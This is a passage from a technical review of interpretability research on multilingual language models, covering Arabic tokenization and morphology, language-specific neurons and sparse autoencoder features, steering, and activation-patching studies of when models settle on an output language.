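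None of these tasks tests roots or patterns. A model could label *kitāb* as a noun without connecting it to *kataba* ("he wrote"), so the results cover only part of what linguists mean by word structure.

The neuron analysis ranks the numbers in the hidden states, which the researchers call neurons, by the size of their weights in the probe. Elsewhere, the term means units in the feed-forward part of the model. Using only 5% to 10% of the neurons gave close to the accuracy of the full set. For MSA tagging and dialect identification, the embedding layer and the last layer contributed the most neurons to this subset, except in ALBERT.

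In CAMeLBERT, the top neurons for different parts of speech overlapped most in the lowest and last layers and least in the middle. Nouns and determiners shared up to 47% of their top neurons, which the researchers attribute to Arabic attaching the definite article to the noun. They conclude that neurons in the embedding layer respond to several properties, while those in the middle layers specialise.

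But the ranking ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. A neuron with a weight of +2 for nouns and −2 for determiners would be on both lists. Some of the overlap may therefore come from neurons that distinguish between two properties rather than respond to both.

### Word reassembly in the early layers

Harrasse and colleagues, who found shared features in the middle layers of their models of five languages, also looked for the cause of errors in Arabic. Their balanced tokenizer had 119,547 entries but still produced 1.97 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.53 per English word. They counted 89% of the Arabic tokens as meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of the English ones.

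They attribute this difference to the structure of Arabic, because the tokenizer gave each language a fair share of its vocabulary. As evidence of the fair share, they report fertility ratios of 1.06 for Arabic and 0.99 for English. A tokenizer that splits text at spaces cannot average fewer than one token per word, so these ratios presumably compare the shared tokenizer's tokens per word with those of a tokenizer made for each language. However, Kashirskiy and colleagues' Arabic tokenizers needed only 1.2 to 1.4 tokens per word when they had 80,000 or more entries. The test texts differed, but how much Arabic words are split seems to depend on the number of vocabulary entries Arabic gets as well as on its structure.

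In the attribution graphs, the first four of the model's 12 layers (layers 0 to 3) reassembled Arabic words that had been split into multiple tokens. When the tokens were whole words, layer 0 sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. Arabic still activated the shared features in layers 5 and 6, but more weakly.

In one test, models had to complete a phrase listing sports, such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all", by naming the category. The model trained on equal amounts of all five languages failed only in Arabic. Harrasse and colleagues measured how strongly the token embeddings pointed towards the features for the answer. The connection was weaker in languages whose words split into more tokens, with a correlation of −0.82.

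This fits their account, but the languages compared also differ in script, grammar and vocabulary. A stronger test would use one model and compare its handling of the same Arabic word as a single token and as several tokens.

### What fine-tuning on Arabic changes

To find out which parts of the model were weak, the researchers continued training copies of it on Arabic, German or Chinese. They assumed that the features that changed most would show what the model had struggled with. The comparison had three steps:

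1. Start with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the base model.
2. Continue training the CLT on the activations of the fine-tuned model, so that every feature has an old and a new version.
3. Calculate the cosine between the two versions, and count the feature as changed if it is below 0.5.

Cosine similarity detects changes in a feature's direction but does not detect when a feature only becomes stronger. Suppose a feature's vector was (3, 0) in the base model. If it becomes (1, 2), the cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the feature counts as changed. If it becomes (6, 0), the cosine is 1 and the feature counts as unchanged, although its effect has doubled.

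Fine-tuning hardly changed the embedding layer. Most of the features it changed were in the late layers, especially the last, where they made words of the target language more likely and had longer vectors than before. Harrasse and colleagues explain that these layers convert meaning shared across languages into words of a particular language, so fine-tuning improves Arabic mainly by strengthening this step.

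But a model that trains only on Arabic can also improve its predictions by making Arabic words more likely in every context. This would change the late layers even if they had not caused the original errors. Kashirskiy and colleagues added new Arabic tokens to Qwen3-0.6B and found that training the last four of its 28 layers along with the new embeddings reduced the loss to 2.43, compared with 4.02 when those layers stayed frozen. They did not try training the early layers instead, so their result does not show whether the late layers caused the errors.

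Fine-tuning also affected the early layers, where the logit lens showed more complete words in the changed features for Arabic and German, but fewer for Chinese. The increase in Arabic and German must come from changes to the early layers themselves, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single run. The researchers suggest instead that the late changes propagate backward.

In a separate experiment, when the model gave a wrong answer, the researchers steered it with the sum of a group of features' vectors. For the sports prompt, strengthening features that promote words for sports produced the correct Arabic answer. For the opposite of "men", they strengthened features for men and women and weakened features that copied "men" from the prompt. They tried strengths of up to 30 in either direction, and steering corrected all the failed examples they present.

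These interventions show that the model can produce the right Arabic word when the relevant features are strong enough, but not why the features were weak. Adding features that promote words for sports would probably help regardless of what caused the error, and the researchers chose how strongly to add them based on the effect on the answer.

### Building words from roots and patterns

Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, tested the output of seven models instead of their hidden states. They first measured how well each tokenizer's cuts match the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. Take وكتابهم (*wa-kitābuhum*, "and their book"), with the morphemes و ("and"), كتاب ("book") and هم ("their"). Three invented ways of splitting it give these scores:

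| Tokens | Number of tokens | Correct cuts made | Morphemes kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| وكتابهم | 1 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| وكت + ابهم | 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| seven single letters | 7 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

A tokenizer fits Arabic morphology well only if it scores high both on keeping morphemes whole and on finding the boundaries between them. A tokenizer that ignores morphology can still get a perfect score on one of these measures, because never splitting a word keeps every morpheme whole and splitting after every character finds every boundary.

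In the main test, the model had to combine a three-consonant root with a pattern. The test included 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with invented ones, which a model cannot have memorised. For instance, the invented root n-f-gh in the pattern CiCāC should give نفاغ (*nifāgh*), but ALLaM wrote نافع (*nāfiʿ*), a real word meaning "useful". In another test, the models had to attach prefixes and suffixes to a given word.

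These are the results for an English prompt with one solved example. The tokenizer scores come from a corpus of MSA:

| Model | Tokens per word | Correct cuts made | Morphemes kept whole | Real roots | Invented roots | Affixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 17% | 56% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 85% | 33% | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 6% | 84% | 67% | 20% | 69% |
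| Fanar | 1.91 | 21% | 49% | 57% | 52% | 44% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 22% | 50% | 44% | 29% | 60% |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 33% | 53% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 27% | 43% | 26% | 10% | 68% |

Alakeel and colleagues conclude that a tokenizer's fit to Arabic morphology is neither necessary nor sufficient for generating correct words. GPT-4 is evidence that a good fit is not necessary, because it handled invented roots almost as well as real ones even though its tokenizer breaks up most morphemes and makes many cuts in the wrong places.

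The evidence that a good fit is not sufficient is weaker, because none of the seven tokenizers fits morphemes well. ALLaM's scored highest overall of the seven at recovering exact morphemes, with 39%, but Farasa, a program designed to segment Arabic, scored 94%. ALLaM's tokenizer keeps morphemes whole mainly by not splitting words. Even Fanar's tokenizer, which is designed to take morphemes into account, found only 21% of the morpheme boundaries.

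The measures of fit also deal with prefixes and suffixes, while the main test deals with consonants and vowels inside the stem. *LangMAP* (2026), another work on tokenizers, could not divide 16.3% of Arabic word types into a prefix, a stem and a suffix. These include plurals such as *kutub* ("books"), which differ from their singulars inside the stem.

Alakeel and colleagues acknowledge that the generation scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Fanar's accuracy on real roots was 57% with the prompt used in the table, but under 1% with an Arabic prompt and no example.

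A larger behavioural test shows that even strong models have not mastered Arabic word forms. Reda and colleagues gave seven models a dictionary word and a list of grammatical properties, and asked for the matching form. The best model, GPT-5.4, got only 67% of 663,804 items right when vowel marks didn't count, and 52% when they did. Fanar-27B got 37% and 22%. GPT-5.4 did better on common forms than on forms absent from a large frequency list, so exposure during training seems to matter.

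GPT-5.4's overall accuracy without vowel marks falls only from 68% to 67% when words have other words attached. But the set without attached words includes many nouns that lack a masculine or feminine form, and GPT-5.4 often invented the missing form. Among words with a full set of forms, accuracy falls from 82% to 67%, although the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives also differs. In a sample of 100 errors on words with attachments, only 4 involved the attached parts, while 39 involved a wrong stem or inflection.

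### Number of tokens and position of the cuts

Harrasse and colleagues link errors to the number of tokens, while Alakeel and colleagues' main conclusion concerns where the tokenizer cuts words. Both can be right. GPT-4's tokenizer makes most of the correct cuts but produces four tokens per word, while ALLaM's makes few correct cuts but produces barely more than one token per word. Harrasse and colleagues also report that their tokenizer cuts Arabic in the wrong places, but they did not vary the cuts to measure the effect.

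Across the seven models, Alakeel and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between fertility (tokens per word) and accuracy, probably because of GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 seems to contradict the claim that more tokens lead to worse results, but the models also differ in size and training data. Reassembling words over four layers takes up a third of a 12-layer model, but presumably a much smaller share of GPT-4. The tasks differ too. Naming a category depends on recognising what words mean, while combining a root with a pattern means rearranging letters, which may be easier when the tokens are close to single letters.

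The studies also differ in their kind of evidence. Abdelali and colleagues found information about word structure inside the models but did not test whether the models use it. Harrasse and colleagues also examined model internals, using graphs and interventions, but covered only a few prompts in small models. Alakeel and colleagues and Reda and colleagues measured behaviour, which cannot show how a model reached its answer. For example, GPT-4 could spend many layers reassembling Arabic words and still score 92% on invented roots.

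Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the same Arabic text with different tokenizers. One comparison could hold the number of tokens fixed and vary where words are split, and another could vary the number of tokens while keeping the splits equally good. Alakeel and colleagues also call for controlled experiments on tokenizer design. With access to the hidden states, researchers could check whether the model reassembles words in fewer layers, as well as whether its answers improve.

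## Neurons and features tied to a single language

A model that shares meaning across languages must still track which language it is reading and which to write. Researchers have therefore searched networks for parts that are active in only one language, first among single neurons and later among sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Switching these parts off can ruin a model's Chinese and leave its English almost intact. Researchers know less about what the parts do, and some serve several languages.

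### Language activation probability entropy

Much of this work uses LAPE, a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language-Specific Neurons*. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text in each language. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
2. For each neuron and language, find the activation probability p, which is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
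3. Divide each p by the sum of the neuron's p values over all languages. The resulting shares q add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares: LAPE = −(sum of q · ln q over all languages).
5. Select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out any neuron whose p is below a threshold in every language.

Three invented neurons show how the score works:

| Neuron | Active in Arabic | Active in English | Active in French | Shares | LAPE |
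|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% of tokens | 3% | 3% | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.33 each | 1.10 |
| C | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |

For neuron A, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 × ln 0.05), or about 0.39. For neuron B, it is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the highest possible value for three languages.

Neuron C has the same score as neuron A because step 3 keeps only the proportions, but it is active on fewer than two Arabic tokens in a thousand and may respond only to a rare name. The threshold is necessary to exclude such neurons. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, so neuron A would pass but neuron C would not.

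The score also depends on which languages the researcher compares. If neuron A responds to Arabic letters, it may be active on 54% of Persian tokens too. Adding Persian to the comparison would then raise its score from 0.39 to 0.90.

### Where the neurons lie and what depends on them

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to three sizes of Llama-2 and to the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They tested Japanese only in Llama-2, because BLOOM was not trained on it. They did not test Arabic, although BLOOM's training text included it.

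Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest Llama-2 as language-specific. A neuron can count for more than one language, and the seven languages' totals add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron belonged to 1.5 languages on average. English had only 836 neurons, while every other language had about 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own, which fits other signs that English is the model's default.

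The language-specific neurons were concentrated at both ends of the network. The second of the 80 layers had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues infer that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into words. BLOOM fits only the second part of this explanation, because its first 20 layers contain almost no language-specific neurons and most lie in the last few of its 30 layers.

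To test whether the model depends on these neurons, the researchers set their activations to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. With all its neurons on, the largest Llama-2 scored between 2.86 (Japanese) and 4.30 (Chinese). The table shows by how many points each rating changed, with the questions and expected answers in the language of each column:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
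|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | **−1.84** | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | **−1.69** | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | **−1.50** | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | **−0.96** | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | **−1.32** | −0.06 |
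| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | **−1.02** |

Each language's rating fell most when its own neurons were switched off, but the neurons were not clearly separated by language. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating by 1.62 points, almost as much as switching off the French ones. About 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which the researchers attribute to shared characters.

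In one example, with the neurons for Simplified Chinese turned off, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English sentences. The answer was still about a climber who had reached the summit, which suggests that turning off the neurons affected the answer's language and script more than its content.

Raising the neurons' activations had the opposite effect. Llama-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. When the researchers set each language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. Quality ratings changed little, though the rating for Vietnamese fell slightly.

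### A proposed workflow through English

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) decoded each layer's hidden states into tokens and found that those from the middle layers were mostly English. They proposed that the first layers convert a question into English, the middle layers solve the task, and the last layers produce the answer in the original language. In this account, the middle layers use attention to reason in English and their feed-forward parts to supply knowledge from several languages.

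To test this workflow, they used their own method for finding neurons. It removes a neuron and measures how far the layer's output moves:

importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with it‖

A neuron here is any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. It counts as specific to a language if its importance is above a threshold for every document in that language. Unlike LAPE, this rule doesn't exclude neurons that are just as important for other languages.

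Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons reduced the average summarisation score across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37 for Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama-2, and from 25.8 to 0.21 for Mistral-7B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. But the method picks neurons whose removal changes the output a lot, while most randomly chosen neurons have little influence. A fairer comparison would remove equally influential neurons that are not tied to a language.

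The researchers then switched off the neurons of one stage at a time. The table gives the change in score, in points, for English and for the average of the other languages:

| Stage switched off | Task | Vicuna: English / others | Mistral: English / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | reading comprehension | −0.5 / −7.9 | −0.9 / −7.4 |
| Task-solving | maths problems | −13.2 / −9.8 | −7.8 / −7.9 |
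| Task-solving, feed-forward only | commonsense questions | −0.3 / −2.0 | −0.1 / −2.4 |
| Generation | summarisation | 0.0 / −1.1 | +0.3 / −1.5 |

The first row is good evidence that the early layers contain something that isn't needed for English. However, Zhao and colleagues chose where each stage begins and ends by tuning on the Chinese part of the same reading test. They interpret the damage to every language in the second row as a sign that the models solve problems in English. The same damage would occur if these neurons did work common to all languages, so the result doesn't show whether the models solve problems in English or in a space shared by all languages.

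Zhao and colleagues also trained only the language-specific neurons of Mistral-7B, using 400 Wikipedia documents per language. The average Arabic score over four tasks rose from 21.7 to 23.4, compared with 21.2 after training random neurons. The English score, averaged over the models trained on Arabic, Vietnamese, Thai and Swahili, rose from 41.1 to 44.6, although this training included no English text. They interpret this as a benefit of a clear division between languages. But English gained about twice as much as Arabic, so the trained neurons seem not to have been specific to Arabic.

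### Why single neurons can mislead

Suppose a neuron is active on most Arabic text and also on chemical formulas in any language. LAPE would classify it as an Arabic neuron because formulas are rare on Wikipedia. Switching it off would also harm the model's chemistry in English, but a test on ordinary English text would hardly detect this. An SAE can in principle represent Arabic text and chemical formulas with separate features.

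Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages, including Arabic, through Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. For every SAE feature and language, they computed a measure of monolinguality:

ν = (average activation in this language) − (average activation in the other nine)

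A feature's ν is its average activation on one language minus its average on the others, so a feature that averages 6 on Arabic and 0.2 elsewhere has a ν of 5.8. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. But a high ν doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to one language, since a feature that averages 60 on Arabic and 50 elsewhere would score 10. Tang and colleagues had tried an entropy score for neurons based on average activations, and found that it led to more damage to other languages than one based on activation probabilities.

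The features respond to the surrounding text as well as the current token. When a Korean noun followed a Spanish sentence opening, the Spanish feature was more active on the noun, and the Korean feature less active, than when the noun stood alone. The effect was larger for French nouns.

To remove a feature, Deng and colleagues took its direction d, scaled to length 1, out of the residual stream:

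x′ = x − (d · x) d

Removing the component of x = (3, 4) along d = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Removing a language's top two features raised the model's prediction loss on that language much more than on other languages, though the size of the effect varied widely between layers.

In some layers, removing the top two French features together increased the French loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Each French feature may partly compensate for the other, so that the loss rises sharply only when both are removed. In six layers of the smallest model, however, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. Removing it there also caused large changes in Spanish, so that feature is not specific to French.

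### Frequent features and language identification

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to SAE features as SAE-LAPE. Features are active so rarely that Tang's threshold would fall to 0.0007 and exclude almost nothing. The researchers therefore kept only features active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples of some language. A feature then counts as specific to one language if its activation probability in every other language is less than half as high. For example, a feature active on 60% of French tokens and at most 29% of tokens in any other language is specific to French. Entropy is used only to describe the selected features.

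A study of Llama-3.2-1B in 15 languages, not including Arabic, found 540 features tied to a single language among about two million. These were mostly in the middle and late layers, unlike the single-language neurons in the second layer of the largest Llama-2 model. Features shared by nine or more languages were mainly in the early and middle layers.

To compare features with LAPE neurons, the researchers suppressed each language's units in all layers at once and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. They suppressed each unit by subtracting a fraction of its maximum activation at every token, even where it was inactive. The table shows the increase in perplexity when that fraction was one tenth. Turkish, which had a normal perplexity of 61.5, was often the most affected of the languages whose units were not suppressed.

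| Language suppressed | Its normal perplexity | Features: own language | Features: Turkish | Neurons: own language | Neurons: Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 28.3 | +484 | +11.0 | +4.0 | +2.3 |
| Spanish | 25.2 | +18.5 | +3.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Hindi | 9.9 | +20.8 | +27.4 | +0.5 | +20.3 |
| French | 18.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 | +1.6 | +4.8 |

Suppressing the Hindi features tripled perplexity on Hindi and raised it by 45% on Turkish. Suppressing the Hindi neurons raised perplexity by only 5% on Hindi but by 33% on Turkish, so these neurons mattered more for Turkish than for Hindi. The features isolate a language better than the neurons do, but how well varies by language.

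Perplexity can also fail to reflect serious damage. At twice this strength, suppressing the Japanese features reduced Llama's English accuracy on XWinograd, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, from 81% to 52%. Suppressing the same features in the perplexity test had raised English perplexity by only 1.0. Suppressing the French features left French accuracy on XWinograd unchanged. When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13, most scores barely changed.

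Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text. They counted how often each language's features were active over all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. This method was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard program for the task, when it used Llama's features, and it did poorly when it used Llama's neurons. In Gemma 2, both versions were broadly comparable to fastText overall but weak for some languages.

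The count favours languages with more features. It classified a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian, partly because her name appeared in Cyrillic and partly because Russian had 26 features and German had 13. Arabic text with many foreign names could cause the same kind of error.

### Choosing the output language with a few features

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the output language of Gemma 2 by editing a single feature in one layer. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and found the features whose average activation differed most between English and the translations. While the model continued an English prompt, they added this average difference to the chosen feature. With the best settings, the output switched to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish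 or French in up to 90% of cases. Editing the middle to late layers worked best. They did not test Arabic.

Deng and colleagues included Arabic when they steered a model to continue a text in a different language. Their steering vector was the difference between the two languages' average hidden states. They added it in three layers, but only at tokens where the original language's top two features were active. They compared this with adding a vector at every token, which they did in only one layer because that method got worse with more layers.

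For Arabic, the feature check reduced the success rate from 88% to 81% in the smaller Gemma 2 and from 84% to 78% in the larger one, but increased it from 85% to 88% in Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced the harm to other languages in all three models. A plain steering vector already worked in more than 80% of cases, so the main benefit of the features was limiting this harm. The results table does not show whether Arabic was the language of the prompt or of the continuation.

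Stronger steering has a cost. Andrylie and colleagues found that larger factors made the target language more likely but also produced more incoherent text.

### Transfer between languages

If these neurons hold a model's ability in a language, strengthening them might help with languages it handles badly. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) tested this with models such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, in which it answers questions about a passage. The experiments used existing methods to find a target language's neurons, then replaced their activations with various summary values, without further training. Accuracy in low-resource languages rose by less than one percentage point.

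This result is compatible with the success of steering, because a neuron can make Indonesian words more likely without helping the model understand an Indonesian passage. It also doesn't directly contradict the gains of Zhao and colleagues, who changed the weights through training. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) responds to the failure by looking for neurons that languages share and using them to choose a bridge language.

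According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), certain neurons move hidden states between the regions for different languages, and many of them serve several languages, partly because related languages follow similar paths. A search for neurons active in only one language may miss these shared neurons.

### Language and culture

A unit can also be active mainly in one language because people write about its topic mostly in that language. Andrylie and colleagues found a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil", and Korean ones for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Their method counts all of these as language-specific.

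*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate neurons tied to culture from those tied to language. The researchers computed LAPE on Wikipedia and a matching score for culture, CAPE, on 10 million tokens of text per culture. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values on each score. They classified neurons selected only by CAPE as purely cultural, and those selected by both scores as combining language and culture.

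The cut-off affects this division, because a neuron that just misses the lowest 1% on LAPE is classed as "purely cultural" even if it is strongly tied to a language. Arabic would allow a better test, since researchers could compare Egyptian and Moroccan newspapers, which come from different cultures but both use Modern Standard Arabic.

### What switching a unit off can show

An ablation shows that a behaviour depends on a unit under the test conditions, but not at which step the unit matters. For example, perplexity on Arabic text rises if the model fails to recognise Arabic words, loses track of the language or can no longer produce Arabic. To separate these causes, a researcher could switch off the supposed Arabic units and have the model answer Arabic questions in English and English questions in Arabic. If only the Arabic answers got worse, the units would mainly serve output. Zhao and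 colleagues switched off different stages, but in their tasks the question and answer were in the same language.

Some of the damage may also come from unnatural activations, since these studies set neurons to zero or subtracted a fixed amount at every token. A better replacement would be the unit's average activation over all languages, which removes the information about language but stays in the normal range.

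## When the model settles content, output language and script

Switching off language neurons can ruin a model's Chinese, but it does not show at which layer the model settles on Chinese as its output language. Activation patching is better suited to this question because researchers can repeat it layer by layer. However, a hidden state can carry both the content and the language of the upcoming output, and an ordinary patch copies both.

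Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used translation to separate output language from content. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer base model, and they did not test Arabic.

### The same sentence translated well and badly

Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, they found 550 sentences whose English translation scored at least 0.90 on an automatic quality measure when the source was Hindi, but below 0.50 when it was Kashmiri. They compared 22 such pairs of directions. In seven, both directions had the same target language, so a patch could improve the content but not change the language. In the other 15, the target languages differed.

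Each prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers took the hidden state at that colon in the good run and put it in place of the state at the colon in the bad run, at a single layer. They intervened only once, before the first new word, and let the model write the rest by itself. They compared four kinds of donor:

| Donor | What the bad run receives | Content of this sentence | Signals common to the good runs |
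|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | the state from the good translation of the same sentence | yes | yes |
| Shuffled | the state from the good translation of another sentence | no | yes |
| Mean | the average state of all the good runs | averaged out | yes |
| Mean difference | its own state, plus the average good state minus the average bad one | only its own | yes |

Suppose that in the bad run the model should translate a Kashmiri sentence about a letter into Chinese, and the shuffled donor comes from a good English translation of a Hindi sentence about oil prices. If the model writes about the letter in English, the patch supplied the language, and later layers took the content from the Kashmiri sentence, which is still in the prompt. If it writes about oil prices, the patch supplied content too. When matched and shuffled donors have the same effect, the effect cannot come from the content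 of the donor's sentence.

### English, then content, then the target language

In six pairs, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. Patching had little effect before layer 15. The effect was measured with chrF++, which scores the overlap in characters and words between the output and the correct English translation out of 100. The gain jumped from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16 with the matched donor, and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled donor. The mean and mean-difference donors did slightly better at layer 16. In each pair, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. The vector at layer 16 therefore supplied the output language but nothing specific to the sentence.

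The donor's content began to affect the translation at layer 17. In the pairs with a shared target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor worsened it by 2.4 points, presumably because it brought in the content of the wrong sentence. At layer 16, the two donors differed by only 0.4 points.

A reading test gave the same layer. It used 943 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 26% and 24%, about chance for four options. Without a patch, accuracy was 10%, because the researchers had chosen questions the model got wrong. The rise to about 25% with an unrelated donor is therefore not evidence of understanding.

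"Content" means something slightly different in the two tests. The state used to answer a multiple-choice question may hold little more than the letter A, B, C or D, while the state before a translation has to help produce a whole sentence. Both tests also examine only the last token of the prompt. The model may have computed the source sentence's meaning at earlier tokens and in earlier layers, with attention moving the result to the last token at layer 17. So the order at this token does not imply that the model selects a language before it represents the sentence's meaning.

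When the good run's target was a language such as Hindi, Russian or Chinese, the output language usually changed only with patches at layers 22 to 24. The patch also worked less often, switching up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. For closely related languages, the estimate of layer 24 therefore rests on few sentences, but logit lens results support it. In translation from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a combined probability of at most 10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

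Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other base models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy, matched donor at the last layer | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Reading accuracy, shuffled donor at the last layer | 27% | 25% | 23% |

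In every model, content comes one layer after English. The separation is least clear in Llama, where the English effect builds over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already does slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13.

### Is English the language of thought or the default output?

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layers 15 and 16 an English default, but the patching results alone support a narrower claim. Copying the layer 16 state from an English-bound run into a Chinese-bound run makes the model write English. If every run carried the same English signal at that layer, the copy would change nothing, so the two states must already differ there. English is special because its signal takes effect about eight layers earlier than that of Russian or Hindi and overrides the target language named in the prompt.

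The logit lens provides the better evidence for a default. In translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The source sentence was in English, though, which may account for part of the rise.

The experiment shows by intervention that English has a privileged place in the choice of output language, which bears on the debate about whether models think in English. It also counts against the idea that the English signal at layer 16 is a draft of the answer, since the state at that layer supplies nothing specific to the sentence. A draft could still form between layers 17 and 23, where content and English words are both present. Qian and Scherrer did not remove the English signal from a run that ends in Chinese, so they cannot show whether the model depends on English at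 that stage. Their result therefore fits Lindsey and colleagues' description of English as the default output better than the stronger claim that models reason in English.

### Causal signals and sparse features

Qian and Scherrer also tested whether a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features carry these language signals. For Gemma they used a published dictionary of about 262,000 features, which reconstructs the hidden states well. They took the mean-difference direction r for a pair of languages and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features could reproduce:

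R² = 1 − ‖r − best combination of the features‖² / ‖r‖²

If r has length 10 and the best combination misses it by a vector of length 7, R² is 1 − 49/100, or 0.51.

| | English, layers 15–16 | Related languages, layers 24–25 |
|---|---|---|
| R² with 50 features | 0.48–0.54 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Outputs switched by the matched donor | 76–97% | 6–7% |
| Outputs switched by selected features | 0–5%, as without a patch | about the same as the matched donor |

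The English signal behaves like a single direction, but no set of features tested reproduced its effect, even with larger sets and stronger steering. A few features almost completely describe the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish, but changing those features, or even the whole hidden state, at the last token has little effect on the output language. Sparsity is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a signal has a causal effect at a given position.

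The second case may arise because the patch acts only once, before the first word, and many Nynorsk and Swedish sentences begin with the same word, such as *Det* ("it"). After that word, the model can still read the original target language from the prompt. Chou and colleagues had more success editing a single feature in the related model Gemma 2, but they did so while the model was writing.

A feature-removal test also gave some support for content arriving at layer 17. The researchers removed from the matched donor every feature that was not shared by nearly all the good runs. This improved the English output by 4.6 points at layer 16, but made it 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28.

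These feature results come mainly from Gemma. In Qwen, selected features also failed to switch the output to English, but the available SAEs for Qwen reconstruct hidden states much less accurately than Gemma's. The SAEs for Llama were too inaccurate for the test.

### Romanised words before Arabic letters

Arabic speakers also write Arabic in Latin letters, so choosing Arabic as the output language does not settle the script. Models seem to use Latin letters internally as well. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens while models produced words in languages with non-Latin scripts. They often found pieces of the word in Latin letters in the layers shortly before the native script appeared, a pattern they named latent romanisation.

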